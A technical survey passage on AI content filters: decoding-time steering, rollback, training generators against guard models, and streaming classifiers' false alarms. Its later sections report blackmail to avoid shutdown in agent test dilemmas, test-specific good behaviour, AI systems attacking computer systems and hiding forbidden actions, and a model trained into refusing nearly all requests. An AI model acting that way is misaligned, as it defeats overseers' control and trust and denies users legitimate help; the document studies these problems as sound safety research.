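Steering saves the most computation when acceptable answers are rare. Botta and colleagues consider a generator that writes random 0s and 1s and a rule that accepts only a string of D zeros. Resampling whole strings until one passes takes D · 2ᴰ calls to the generator on average, while checking each digit as it is written, with a perfect checker, takes 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls against 40. Few innocent requests have acceptable answers this rare, so for most products the bigger benefit of steering is that the user can start reading sooner.

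The checks can take a lot of computation, however. Modern language models choose from vocabularies that often exceed 100,000 tokens, so scoring every candidate at every step is usually impractical. Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most likely tokens. Lipkin and colleagues instead draw one token from the generator's distribution and check it. If it fails, they remove it and draw again. The resulting tokens follow the same distribution as if the whole vocabulary had been checked, but this typically takes only two or three checks. In a test where the output had to match a pattern, this method took 0.13 seconds per example, compared with 6.91 seconds for checking every token.

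On its own, this faster method has the same flaw as banning final words. To correct it, Lipkin and colleagues have the model write several drafts in parallel. At each step they estimate what share of the next token's probability passes the check and multiply the draft's weight by that share. Copies of drafts with higher weights tend to replace those with low weights. In the example above, a draft that opens with A ends up with a weight of 0.9, and one that opens with B ends up with 0.25. Multiplying the 60/40 split by these weights gives 0.54 to 0.10, which is the correct 84/16 split.

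The correction takes time. When Lipkin and colleagues asked a small Llama model to write documents matching a given template in JSON, a strict data format, 68% of its unsteered attempts succeeded, at 2.4 seconds each. Checking token by token raised this to 78% in 3.8 seconds, and five weighted drafts raised it to 90% in 10.5 seconds. Writing ten complete drafts and discarding the invalid ones reached 85% in 6.2 seconds. JSON also favors steering, because a program can often tell for certain that a partial document can no longer be completed correctly, which no program can do for the first half of a love scene.

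Steering in larger steps also saves computation. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) generate several candidates for the next block of text, keep the one predicted to lead to the best answer, and continue from there. The user waits for one block instead of a whole answer. In a deliberately simple test, where the goal was to make replies longer, choosing among six candidates per block worked about as well as choosing among 50 complete replies. When the goal was to make replies helpful and harmless, choosing among blocks helped substantially, but less than choosing among complete replies. Adjusting individual tokens helped little.

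The scorers were probably part of the problem. Their choice between two complete replies matched people's preference 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training scores. Unfinished text is even harder to judge. But a scorer that Mudgal and colleagues trained for one PaLM 2 model also worked on another without retraining, whereas probes often need repair when the model changes.

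### When the scores are wrong

Small errors in V can add up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a generator that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random and a rule that forbids *c*. Correct steering would produce *a* and *b* equally often. If the scorer overrates every fragment that ends in *a* by 10%, the generator picks *a* 52.4% of the time. The excess is too small to notice over 100 letters, but a text of 10,000 letters contains about 5,238 *a*'s instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many.

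The errors compound because the scores are inconsistent with one another. A correct score for an opening equals the average of the scores one token later, weighted by how likely each token is. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if a scorer's estimates fit together in this way, its errors don't grow with the length of the text, even if the estimates are somewhat off. The usual training doesn't guarantee this consistency.

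A scorer that reacts one token late can't steer the choice of the next token, because its score depends only on the earlier tokens and is therefore the same for every candidate. This delay would hardly matter for an output filter, because stopping an answer one token late is nearly as good as stopping it on time.

Developers can also steer too hard. Many methods multiply each token's probability by e^(λV), where λ sets the strength, and so adjust the odds throughout every answer. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, point out that this often changes answers that would have been safe anyway. Their alternative removes a token only if V falls below a threshold, c, and leaves the relative odds of the other tokens alone. If V is exact, the share of safe answers that this disturbs is at most

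c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p,

where p is the chance that an unsteered answer to the request is safe. (Across many requests, the second factor becomes an average.) At p = 0.95, a threshold of 0.2 disturbs no more than 1.3% of safe answers and a threshold of 0.5 no more than 5.3%.

However, the method doesn't reproduce p*. In the example with two openings, a threshold of 0.2 keeps both A and B and removes only the rejected endings, so it gives the same 60/40 split as the simple ban. A threshold of 0.3 removes B altogether, including the 16% of acceptable scenes that began with it. (The formula would have allowed a loss of up to 24%.) No threshold value gives the 84/16 split of p*. For a product whose answers are nearly always acceptable, leaving good drafts alone may matter more than getting these proportions right.

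A threshold also limits the harm from a poor scorer, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. The formula no longer holds when the scores are estimated, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold by testing it on a separate collection of safe answers, much as filter developers set theirs on harmless chats. They report that, across several datasets, their method balanced safety, helpfulness and similarity to the original model better than earlier steering methods did.

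The most dramatic evidence that constant steering damages writing comes from *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The study used contrastive decoding, which steers with a second generator instead of a classifier. At every token, the researchers subtracted the scores of an uncensored model, prompted to be unsafe, from those of a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. At full strength, this cut harmful answers from 12.3% to 6.6% but left the text of little use. For answers that had needed no steering, a quality score based on comparisons with GPT-4o fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

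### Erasing and rewriting

A late or uncertain score can still show that the last few words were a mistake, so several methods let the generator go back. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a random walk that sometimes adds a token and sometimes erases one, with odds that depend on the scores. If the walk runs long enough and the scores for finished texts are right, its outputs follow p* even when the scores for unfinished texts are imperfect.

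Botta and colleagues use a simpler rule. When a checker flags the text, the program erases a few tokens and replaces them with the generator's most likely choices. They tested this on CodeLlama, a model for writing code, by having it write test cases for a short function. The share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. With a checker that gave random scores, it was 66.3%, so the gain came from the checker's information and not merely from rewriting. Their checker was a single linear layer on CodeLlama's activations, much like the probes Anthropic uses.

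How far back the program goes matters. In another experiment, a small model had to complete strings of matching brackets from starting points where it had previously failed. It succeeded 37% of the time when Botta and colleagues erased one token before letting it continue, and 79% of the time when they erased eight. The error often occurred well before it became obvious.

CARE applies the same idea to safety. A guard model checks the answer every 20 tokens, while the product hides the latest 40 from the user. If the guard flags the answer, the program erases the hidden tokens, returns the generator to its earlier state and rewrites the passage with steering, up to five times. When full-strength contrastive decoding was used only for these rewrites, 4.6% of answers were harmful and the quality score was 49.6. When it was applied to every token, 6.6% were harmful and the quality score was near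 zero.

Letting the generator try again helped much less, leaving 10.1% of answers harmful. The prompts came from a safety-testing dataset, and after a rollback the generator still works from the same request and the same first half of an answer, so another bad continuation is likely. Hu and colleagues got the best balance of safety and quality by asking the generator to criticize what it had just written, in words beginning "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This left 4.5% of answers harmful, with a quality score of 56.0 compared with 58.3 for plain rewriting.

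The user sees that criticism in place of the erased text. This is a reasonable way to back out of answering a request about bombs. But after a false alarm in an adventure story, the player would get an apology in the middle of a scene, which is hardly better than a refusal. Rewriting the scene without comment would suit a game better, but that version was the least effective at removing harmful content.

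Users also had to wait an average of 57 tokens with a 40-token buffer, including the 40 before anything appears. A larger buffer cut harmful answers to about 1% at an average delay of 120 tokens, while extra retries with a small buffer couldn't get the rate much below 4.5%. Again, going back further helped more than retrying from nearly the same place. The guard also adds computation, since CARE's original one had to run as a full generative model at every check. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes replacing that guard with a streaming classifier that scores each token as it arrives.

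Most of these methods need access to the generator's sampler. FUDGE requires the probability of each candidate token and a classifier that divides text into the same tokens as the generator. CARE has to erase tokens and restore the generator's internal state. A company that runs its own model can do this, but one that buys finished text usually can't. The buyer can still resample, much as AI Dungeon does, or use best-of-n, which generates several outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one.

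### Steering images

Image generators were an early chance to use steering in a mass-market product. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. At each step, a classifier can indicate which small changes would make the final picture more acceptable, and the program pushes the picture in that direction. This push corresponds to multiplying a token's probability by V.

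OpenAI used this method with its image model DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version of the model sometimes produced suggestive pictures that nobody had asked for, especially of women. One prompt that led to such a picture described a person "enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park". OpenAI built a classifier to detect these images. When it flagged one, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the process away from whatever had triggered the flag.

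Because steering began only after a flag, a false alarm led to a second attempt and perhaps a slightly different picture instead of a block. This was useful because the classifier made many mistakes. On one of OpenAI's test sets, better training data and settings cut the classifier's false positive rate from 22.3% to 10.4%, while it still caught about 88% of racy images. On prompts chosen to provoke unrequested racy images, the share of racy outputs fell to 0.7% in the launch version. That drop can't be attributed to steering alone, because OpenAI also changed other safeguards before launch.

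In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) had already steered an image model, Stable Diffusion, without a separate classifier. The model is open, and its training images came largely unfiltered from the web. When they asked it for "japanese body", over 75% of the images showed nudity. The average across the 50 countries they tried was 35%. The training data had the same bias, so this is the image equivalent of AI Dungeon's drift.

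Safe Latent Diffusion describes the unwanted content in a list of words that includes "hate", "harassment", "nudity" and "weapons". At each step, the model predicts the noise in the picture three times: with no text, with the user's prompt, and with the list. Ordinary generation moves from the first prediction toward the second. Safe Latent Diffusion also moves away from the third, but only in the parts of the prediction where the prompt is leading toward the unwanted content. It can start a few steps late to preserve the overall composition.

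Schramowski and colleagues report that the method suppressed inappropriate content without harming image quality overall. They also published a test set of 4,703 prompts from real users, many of which look harmless but still produce inappropriate pictures. The method needs no extra training, but it depends on the model's associations with the words on the list, so a separate classifier might catch inappropriate content that the model doesn't associate with those words.

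OpenAI has since changed how it makes images. In March 2025 it introduced an image generator built into GPT-4o, its chat model at the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) calls the generator a new approach compared with the DALL·E 3 series. The safeguards OpenAI describes for later products rely on blocking. For Sora 2, its 2025 video model, it lists classifiers that check prompts, video frames and audio transcripts. It describes the same checks on inputs and finished pictures for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in 2026, and ChatGPT Images 2.5. In version 2.5, a model trained by OpenAI to reason about a prompt's purpose makes these checks.

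## The case for training the model to stay within the rules

The main argument for training-time alignment is that a model that rarely writes anything forbidden will trip its filter less often. In the earlier example, the filter has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. If 2% of replies are bad and flags are independent, only 9% of 100-reply sessions finish without an interruption. Cutting the share of bad replies to 0.1% raises that to 55%. Eliminating bad replies would raise it only to 61%, because the filter would still flag some acceptable ones.

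A model that correctly interprets a request can leave out the dangerous part and answer the rest, which a filter can't do. Training also adds no delay when the product is in use, unlike steering. But it puts the rules in the generator's weights, so changing them requires retraining.

### The same target as steering

In reinforcement learning, the generator answers many requests, a scoring program gives each answer a reward, r, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. On its own, this can push a model toward a few odd answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, p. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which compares how probable the new model, q, and the original model make each answer. It is the average of log(q/p) over the new model's answers. Training then maximizes

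average reward − β · KL(q‖p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q is

q*(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r/β) / C,

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that maximizing the reward minus the penalty is the same as minimizing the divergence between q and q*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting it into the objective gives β · log C − β · KL(q‖q*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals q*. In the Bayesian reading that *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also sets out, the original model is the starting belief and the reward is new evidence.

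Suppose accepted answers get a reward of 0 and flagged answers get −c. The formula then multiplies the weight of flagged answers by exp(−c/β) and leaves the weight of accepted answers unchanged. In the earlier example, where 64% of scenes passed the filter, a penalty of c = 3β leaves 2.7% of scenes flagged, and c = 5β leaves 0.4%. As c grows without limit, the flagged share approaches zero, C approaches the pass probability Z, and q* approaches p*, the restricted distribution that exact steering produces.

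Steering and training have the same target but differ in the computation they need and the errors they produce. Steering needs extra computation for every answer, while training needs it only once. After training, however, a single set of weights has to give the right probabilities for every request, including kinds that the training never covered.

Training that falls short of p* is also likely to err on the side of dropping acceptable answers. In the same example, a generator that never wrote the acceptable scenes beginning with opening B would score only 0.17β lower on the training objective. Writing flagged scenes even 1% of the time lowers the score by more than that once c is large.

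The formula also shows why a reward based only on whether the output passes the filter can produce too many refusals. Suppose the original model responds to a dangerous request with full instructions 97% of the time, a refusal 2% of the time and a safe partial answer 1% of the time. If training eliminates only the full instructions, the model refuses two-thirds of the time. If the partial answer also gets an extra reward of 2β for being useful, its weight is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the model gives it 79% of the time.

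### Rewarding safe partial answers

OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for usefulness during its safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with training a model either to comply or to refuse, using the example of o3, an earlier OpenAI model that had learned to do this. o3 gave full electrical details for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when the wording was slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even in response to the first wording, but pointed to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered a circuit template without numbers.

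The training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request, the written safety rules and an instruction to consult them. OpenAI records the model's reasoning and answer, discards unsafe answers, removes the rules from the request and trains a new model on the result. The new model learns to reason from the rules without having them in the prompt. It also learns when to answer in full, when to answer partly and in general terms, and when to refuse with a brief reason and some alternatives.

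The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

r = h · s,

where h is the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, each from 0 to 1. A complete but plainly dangerous answer earns nothing, because s is 0. A bare refusal earns almost nothing either, because h is close to 0. The model can earn a high reward by doing what the user asked or, where the rules forbid that, by explaining the risk and offering something useful instead. Minor violations lower s less than serious ones. Since the reward never falls below zero, it is a softer constraint than the unlimited penalty that leads to p*.

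OpenAI also rewrote its rules on wrongdoing to fit this method. The model should now consider whether its answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the request seeks advice or instructions for wrongdoing. A question about how car thieves operate now gets a broad overview of well-known methods, but if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information.

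Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, sampled four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade them. The new method improved safety on ambiguous prompts, while safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous prompts and by more than a point for malicious ones.

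The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2. Still, the grader tended to class ambiguous requests as malicious, so some of the people who sent them probably had legitimate reasons. The improvement was small for users with plainly harmless requests.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about topics related to wrongdoing. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version that had learned to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

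The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than safety training, but results for the controlled pair shifted in the same direction.

The effect of this on a product's block rate is uncertain, because Yuan and colleagues measured safety with graders and reviewers, not with an output filter. A careful partial answer about explosives contains more text that a filter could misclassify than a one-line refusal does. If the filter follows stricter rules than the generator learned, blocks could increase.

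Developers can also try to get the same kind of answer without retraining. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses steering to turn refusals into explanations and constructive alternatives while keeping the decision to refuse.

### Using a guard model as the reward

The most direct way to reduce flags is to train the generator on a classifier's verdicts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training Qwen3-4B, a small generator from Alibaba's Qwen family of open models, with Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team's own guard model, as the classifier. It uses two rewards. The guard-only reward is 1 if Qwen3Guard rates both the generator's reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward is a second model's helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals.

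The team drew its training requests from a collection of harmful prompts, some of them disguised. The generator answered each request eight times, and the team kept only the requests that produced both safe and unsafe answers. If all eight answers get the same verdict, there is no contrast between safe and unsafe answers to train on.

Two other models judged the results: WildGuard, a guard model from outside the Qwen family, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model. The table gives results for the generator when it answers without reasoning first.

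| | Original | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by WildGuard | 64.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Safe answers, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Win rate on a test of general requests | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

With the guard-only reward, the generator learned to refuse nearly everything. The test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole set, the generator refused at least about 135 of the harmless prompts. Exact sampling from p* would hardly change the answers to harmless requests, since almost all of those answers already pass. The results probably differ because every training request was harmful, so the reward did not discourage refusing harmless ones.

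The hybrid reward avoided this. The generator refused less often than before training, even though most of the test prompts were harmful, and WildGuard rated almost all its answers safe. Before training, the larger judge flagged 52.5% of answers as unsafe and WildGuard flagged 35.3%, a ratio of about 1.5. After training, the figures were 13.5% and 1.9%, a ratio of about seven. Since the reward also came from a guard model, training may have removed a larger share of the problems that guard models detect than of the ones they miss.

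Training can also affect unrelated abilities, which a separate filter leaves unchanged. When the generator reasoned before answering, the hybrid reward lowered its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 55.9% to 51.2%, and its score on a mathematics competition from 65.6% to 63.5%. Its win rate on general requests rose from 13.7% to 16.6%.

A generator trained this way also inherits one version of the rules. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for content that some policies allow and others forbid, and a company that uses it as a filter can count such content as safe or unsafe. The team scored the guard on several collections of labelled prompts using F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of unsafe prompts it catches. On one collection with strict rules, the 4-billion-parameter guard scored 90.8 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe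 and 76.3 when they counted as safe. On a more permissive collection from OpenAI, the scores were 68.3 and 80.7.

The guard-only reward counted controversial answers as unsafe, so training built that choice into the generator's weights. A game with several content settings, like AI Dungeon, would need a generator trained to follow a different rule for each setting.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) also takes its rewards from Qwen3Guard and treats borderline requests separately. A safe answer earns up to 1.5 points for a harmful request but only 0.5 for a sensitive one, and answers to sensitive requests can earn a separate reward for complying.

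### Learning to discard a bad start

Even a well-trained generator sometimes begins an answer badly, which makes the rest more likely to be bad too. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to abandon such answers. The model writes a reset marker and starts over, and the program deletes everything up to the marker before the user gets the answer. Unlike in CARE, the generator itself triggers the restart. The theory is that a model can evaluate an answer more easily once part of it exists.

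The researchers began with pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request. They cut each unsafe answer at random points until Llama Guard 2, an open guard model, classified the fragment as unsafe. They then trained the generator to follow that fragment with the reset marker and the safe answer. They excluded the fragment from the training objective so that the generator wouldn't learn to write unsafe openings.

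After this first stage, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used the marker on only 0.2% of test prompts. The second stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The better response in some pairs reset after an unsafe opening instead of carrying on, and in others it finished a safe answer instead of abandoning it for an unsafe one. After this stage, Llama reset on 49.9% of the test prompts.

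On 1,033 prompts from safety tests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.3% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.6% to 6.1% for a smaller model, Gemma 2. Scores on a general conversation test stayed about the same for Gemma and rose somewhat for Llama. But Llama Guard 2 both selected the training examples and scored the results, so some of the improvement may be closer agreement with that classifier.

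Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes reset after a harmless opening. When this happens, the user still gets an answer, but later. On the safety prompts, the first useful word arrived about a second later on average, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. On ordinary tasks the models almost never reset.

The developer can also adjust this behavior without retraining by lowering the marker's probability. A small reduction removed most of the delay and kept safety about the same, but the largest reduction tested doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

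Starting over suits a harmful request better than a long story with one bad paragraph. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that throwing away pages of text because of a single sentence is wasteful. Its method, BSAFE, lets the model go back to any point and replace only the offending part. Developers can switch off backtracking for individual rules.

The repairs may reduce quality, however. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on data made with BSAFE's recipe did much worse on general chat than a standard model. It also proposes a shorter procedure, in which the model names the type of violation and then states how far to go back, without copying out the passage it will replace.

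### How far the training carries over

No training set can include every request, so this approach depends on how well good behavior carries over to new situations. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from tests of serious misconduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They compared how well different kinds of training carried over, but did not measure filter flags.

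The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in which the model always behaved well. This reduced its average misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training, much as OpenAI does with its safety rules. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and using roughly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%. The examples worked better when they included good reasons as well as good behavior.

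Training on three million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model also did better on a broader audit for many kinds of misconduct, while training on the test-like scenarios had not reduced misconduct on such audits. The quality of the advice was essential. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19%.

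A model can pass a test because it has learned that kind of test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail evaluation, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trained a generator on the prompts that most often trip the filter could likewise see fewer flags on those prompts but little change elsewhere.

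Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text. Faced with one of these dilemmas, Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act as an AI in such a story might. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is worrying for interactive fiction, where the model speaks as dozens of characters and the story's conventions cause it to drift.

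Broader safety training reduced misconduct. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to these chats made misconduct fall faster during training, even though the model never needed the tools. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

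Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published that December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment is a general judgment, not a controlled comparison, but it is compatible with the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out failures in other situations.

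These gaps are a reason to keep a filter behind even a well-trained generator, though filters have limits too. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from standard cryptographic assumptions that a filter weaker than its generator can't catch every harmful request or answer. A defender of filters can reply that a filter doesn't need to catch everything, as long as getting past it takes an attacker more effort than the answer is worth.

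## Whether false alarms start with the filter or with the model

Whether a company should improve its filter or its generator depends partly on which of them causes the unwanted flags.

Researchers can test both explanations. If the filter is mostly at fault, its accuracy should change when a different generator answers the same requests, or when the same answer is reworded. If the generator is mostly at fault, people reading the flagged text should agree with most of the flags.

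### Changing only the generator

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on ten open language models of the time, using the models' answers to requests meant to get past their safety training. For each guard on each model's answers, they measured accuracy, again using F1, and calibration error, the average gap between a guard's confidence and how often it is right. A guard that is 95% confident but right 70% of the time has a gap of 25 points. The table shows how much four of the guards varied across the ten language models.

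| Guard model | F1, lowest to highest | Calibration error, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4 to 74.6 | 10.5 to 49.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 to 91.2 | 17.1 to 36.5 |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 to 92.6 | 14.4 to 26.2 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 to 94.5 | 9.2 to 37.3 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that some guards did badly because they were trained on one model's answers. Llama Guard's training answers came from Llama models, for example, while WildGuard's came from a more varied group. But Llama Guard got its lowest F1, 44.4, on answers from Llama 2, a model from the same family. Seven of the other eight guards also scored lowest on Llama 2.

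Much of the variation more likely arose because Llama 2 refused more often, so fewer of its answers were harmful. F1 falls when harmful answers are rare, even if the guard is just as good at recognizing them. For example, a guard that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 84 when half the answers are harmful and 59 when a tenth are. Llama Guard's calibration error was also smallest on Llama 2's answers, which fits this explanation if most were refusals that the guard passed correctly and with high confidence. The F1 scores therefore can't show how much of the variation came from the filter.

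The filters do have a calibration problem. Several of the guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence, and the average calibration error ranged from 11.4 to 28.0 points across four collections of labeled answers. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, reduced the error for most guards. But it doesn't change the order of the scores or any verdict at the 50% cutoff, so it removes no false alarms there. Pinneri and Louizos found that their retraining on paraphrases improved calibration as well as consistency.

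A cleaner test keeps the harmfulness of the answers fixed and changes only the writing style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 50 safe and 50 unsafe answers as bullet points, news reports and stories. Human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels almost perfectly. In the story style, Llama Guard 3's false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%, or three more of the 50 safe answers. The other three filters flagged fewer safe answers when they were written as stories, but also missed more unsafe ones. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%. So a filter's accuracy depends on style, but fiction doesn't always cause more false alarms.

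Many products look up documents and add them to the user's request, and a filter may read those documents too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this changes the filter's verdict on the same answer. The researchers collected about 54,000 answers from eight language models and had five filters judge each one twice, once with the original request and once with harmless Wikipedia passages added to the request. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

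The rate of changed verdicts also depended on which model had written the answer. Answers from Google's Gemma 7B produced the fewest changes in Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 but the most in gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model used as a guard. This partly confirms Liu and colleagues' finding, although She and colleagues measured consistency across generators rather than accuracy. The result also suggests that how hard a model's answers are to filter depends on the guard, so a company would have to test its own pairing of model and guard.

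### Training data and real traffic

OpenAI had encountered the gap between training data and real use while building its own moderation filter. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that classifiers trained on public datasets did poorly on the company's production traffic. The public examples were short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while OpenAI's customers sent much longer texts, many of which contained worked examples for the model to imitate. The public datasets also defined their categories differently from OpenAI.

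Collecting better examples was difficult because undesired content was rare. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Markov and colleagues therefore scored a large random batch of traffic with their current filter and sent three groups of texts to human labelers: a random sample, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the filter was least certain. This method found up to 22 times as many undesired examples as random sampling and improved performance on rare categories up to tenfold.

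A filter can also learn the wrong rule from an unbalanced training set. Earlier versions of OpenAI's filter confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. The researchers added 69,000 artificial sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects, such as a black blanket, so that neither an insult nor a group's name would be enough on its own for the filter to flag a sentence. The average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy across all thresholds, rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on hateful content.

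### Judging an unfinished answer

A streaming classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete, and a harmless answer can look harmful at first. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a filter that stops a text about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". Such a filter may estimate the risk correctly from the partial text and still block a good answer.

Training labels usually describe whole answers, which makes the problem worse. If developers label every partial version of a harmful answer "unsafe", they teach the classifier that even the answer's first word, such as "I" or "The", is unsafe. Qwen3Guard's streaming version instead learns to find the first token at which an answer has become unsafe. Smoothing the scores, as Anthropic does with its probes, reduces flags from isolated words, but developers still have to decide what the score for an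 unfinished answer should mean.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, define it as a forecast. Their filter, StreamGuard, estimates the average harm of the answers that could follow from the text so far:

R(x, s) = average of harm(x, s + continuation),

where x is the request, s is the unfinished answer, and harm runs from 0 to 1. If the continuations came from the product's own generator and the judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, R would equal 1 − V, where V is the chance of acceptance used in steering.

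The researchers produced training targets by having four Llama and Qwen models write four continuations each, scoring all 16 with Qwen3Guard and averaging the scores. They then tested StreamGuard on 813 unsafe answers and on the harmless answers in XSTest-Resp, a collection of replies to XSTest's questions. In the table, "on time" means by the end of the sentence that human or machine annotation marks as unsafe.

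| Filter (about 8 billion parameters) | Unsafe answers flagged on time | Unsafe answers never flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average of 16 continuations | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, most harmful continuation only | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, continuations from Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
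| StreamGuard, continuations from Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Forecasting caught more harmful answers but hardly changed the false alarms. The smaller versions had mixed results. The three-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 6.0% of the harmless answers, compared with 4.9% for a slightly larger Qwen3Guard. The timing test is also easier than it sounds and provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful later, because the marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the unsafe answers.

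In the last two rows, the risk of the same opening varied with the model that finished it, so the right score for an unfinished answer depends partly on which model is writing it. A filter trained on continuations from a model that often produces harmful content could therefore overestimate the risk when it screens a model that rarely does.

Wang and colleagues' filter, FreoStream, checks a flagged answer a second time before blocking it. When a small streaming classifier flags a token, a second copy of the model, with extra training, summarizes how the answer will probably continue, reasons about it and classifies the answer as safe or unsafe. The system blocks the answer only if both checks classify it as unsafe. The answer continues to appear during the second check, which saves time but can expose more text before a block.

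Wang and colleagues also tried to separate the filter's mistakes from the generator's refusals. They collected answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to harmless but sensitive requests from four test sets and removed the bare refusals. On the remaining GPT-4o answers, the original streaming classifier had an over-refusal rate of 28.4%, compared with 7.2% for FreoStream. On the DeepSeek-R1 answers, the rates were 19.4% and 9.4%. Almost all of the improvement came from FreoStream's second look, without which its rates were 28.7% and 20.9%. A larger version of the original classifier, with eight billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion, also had lower rates, at 11.4% and 11.3%.

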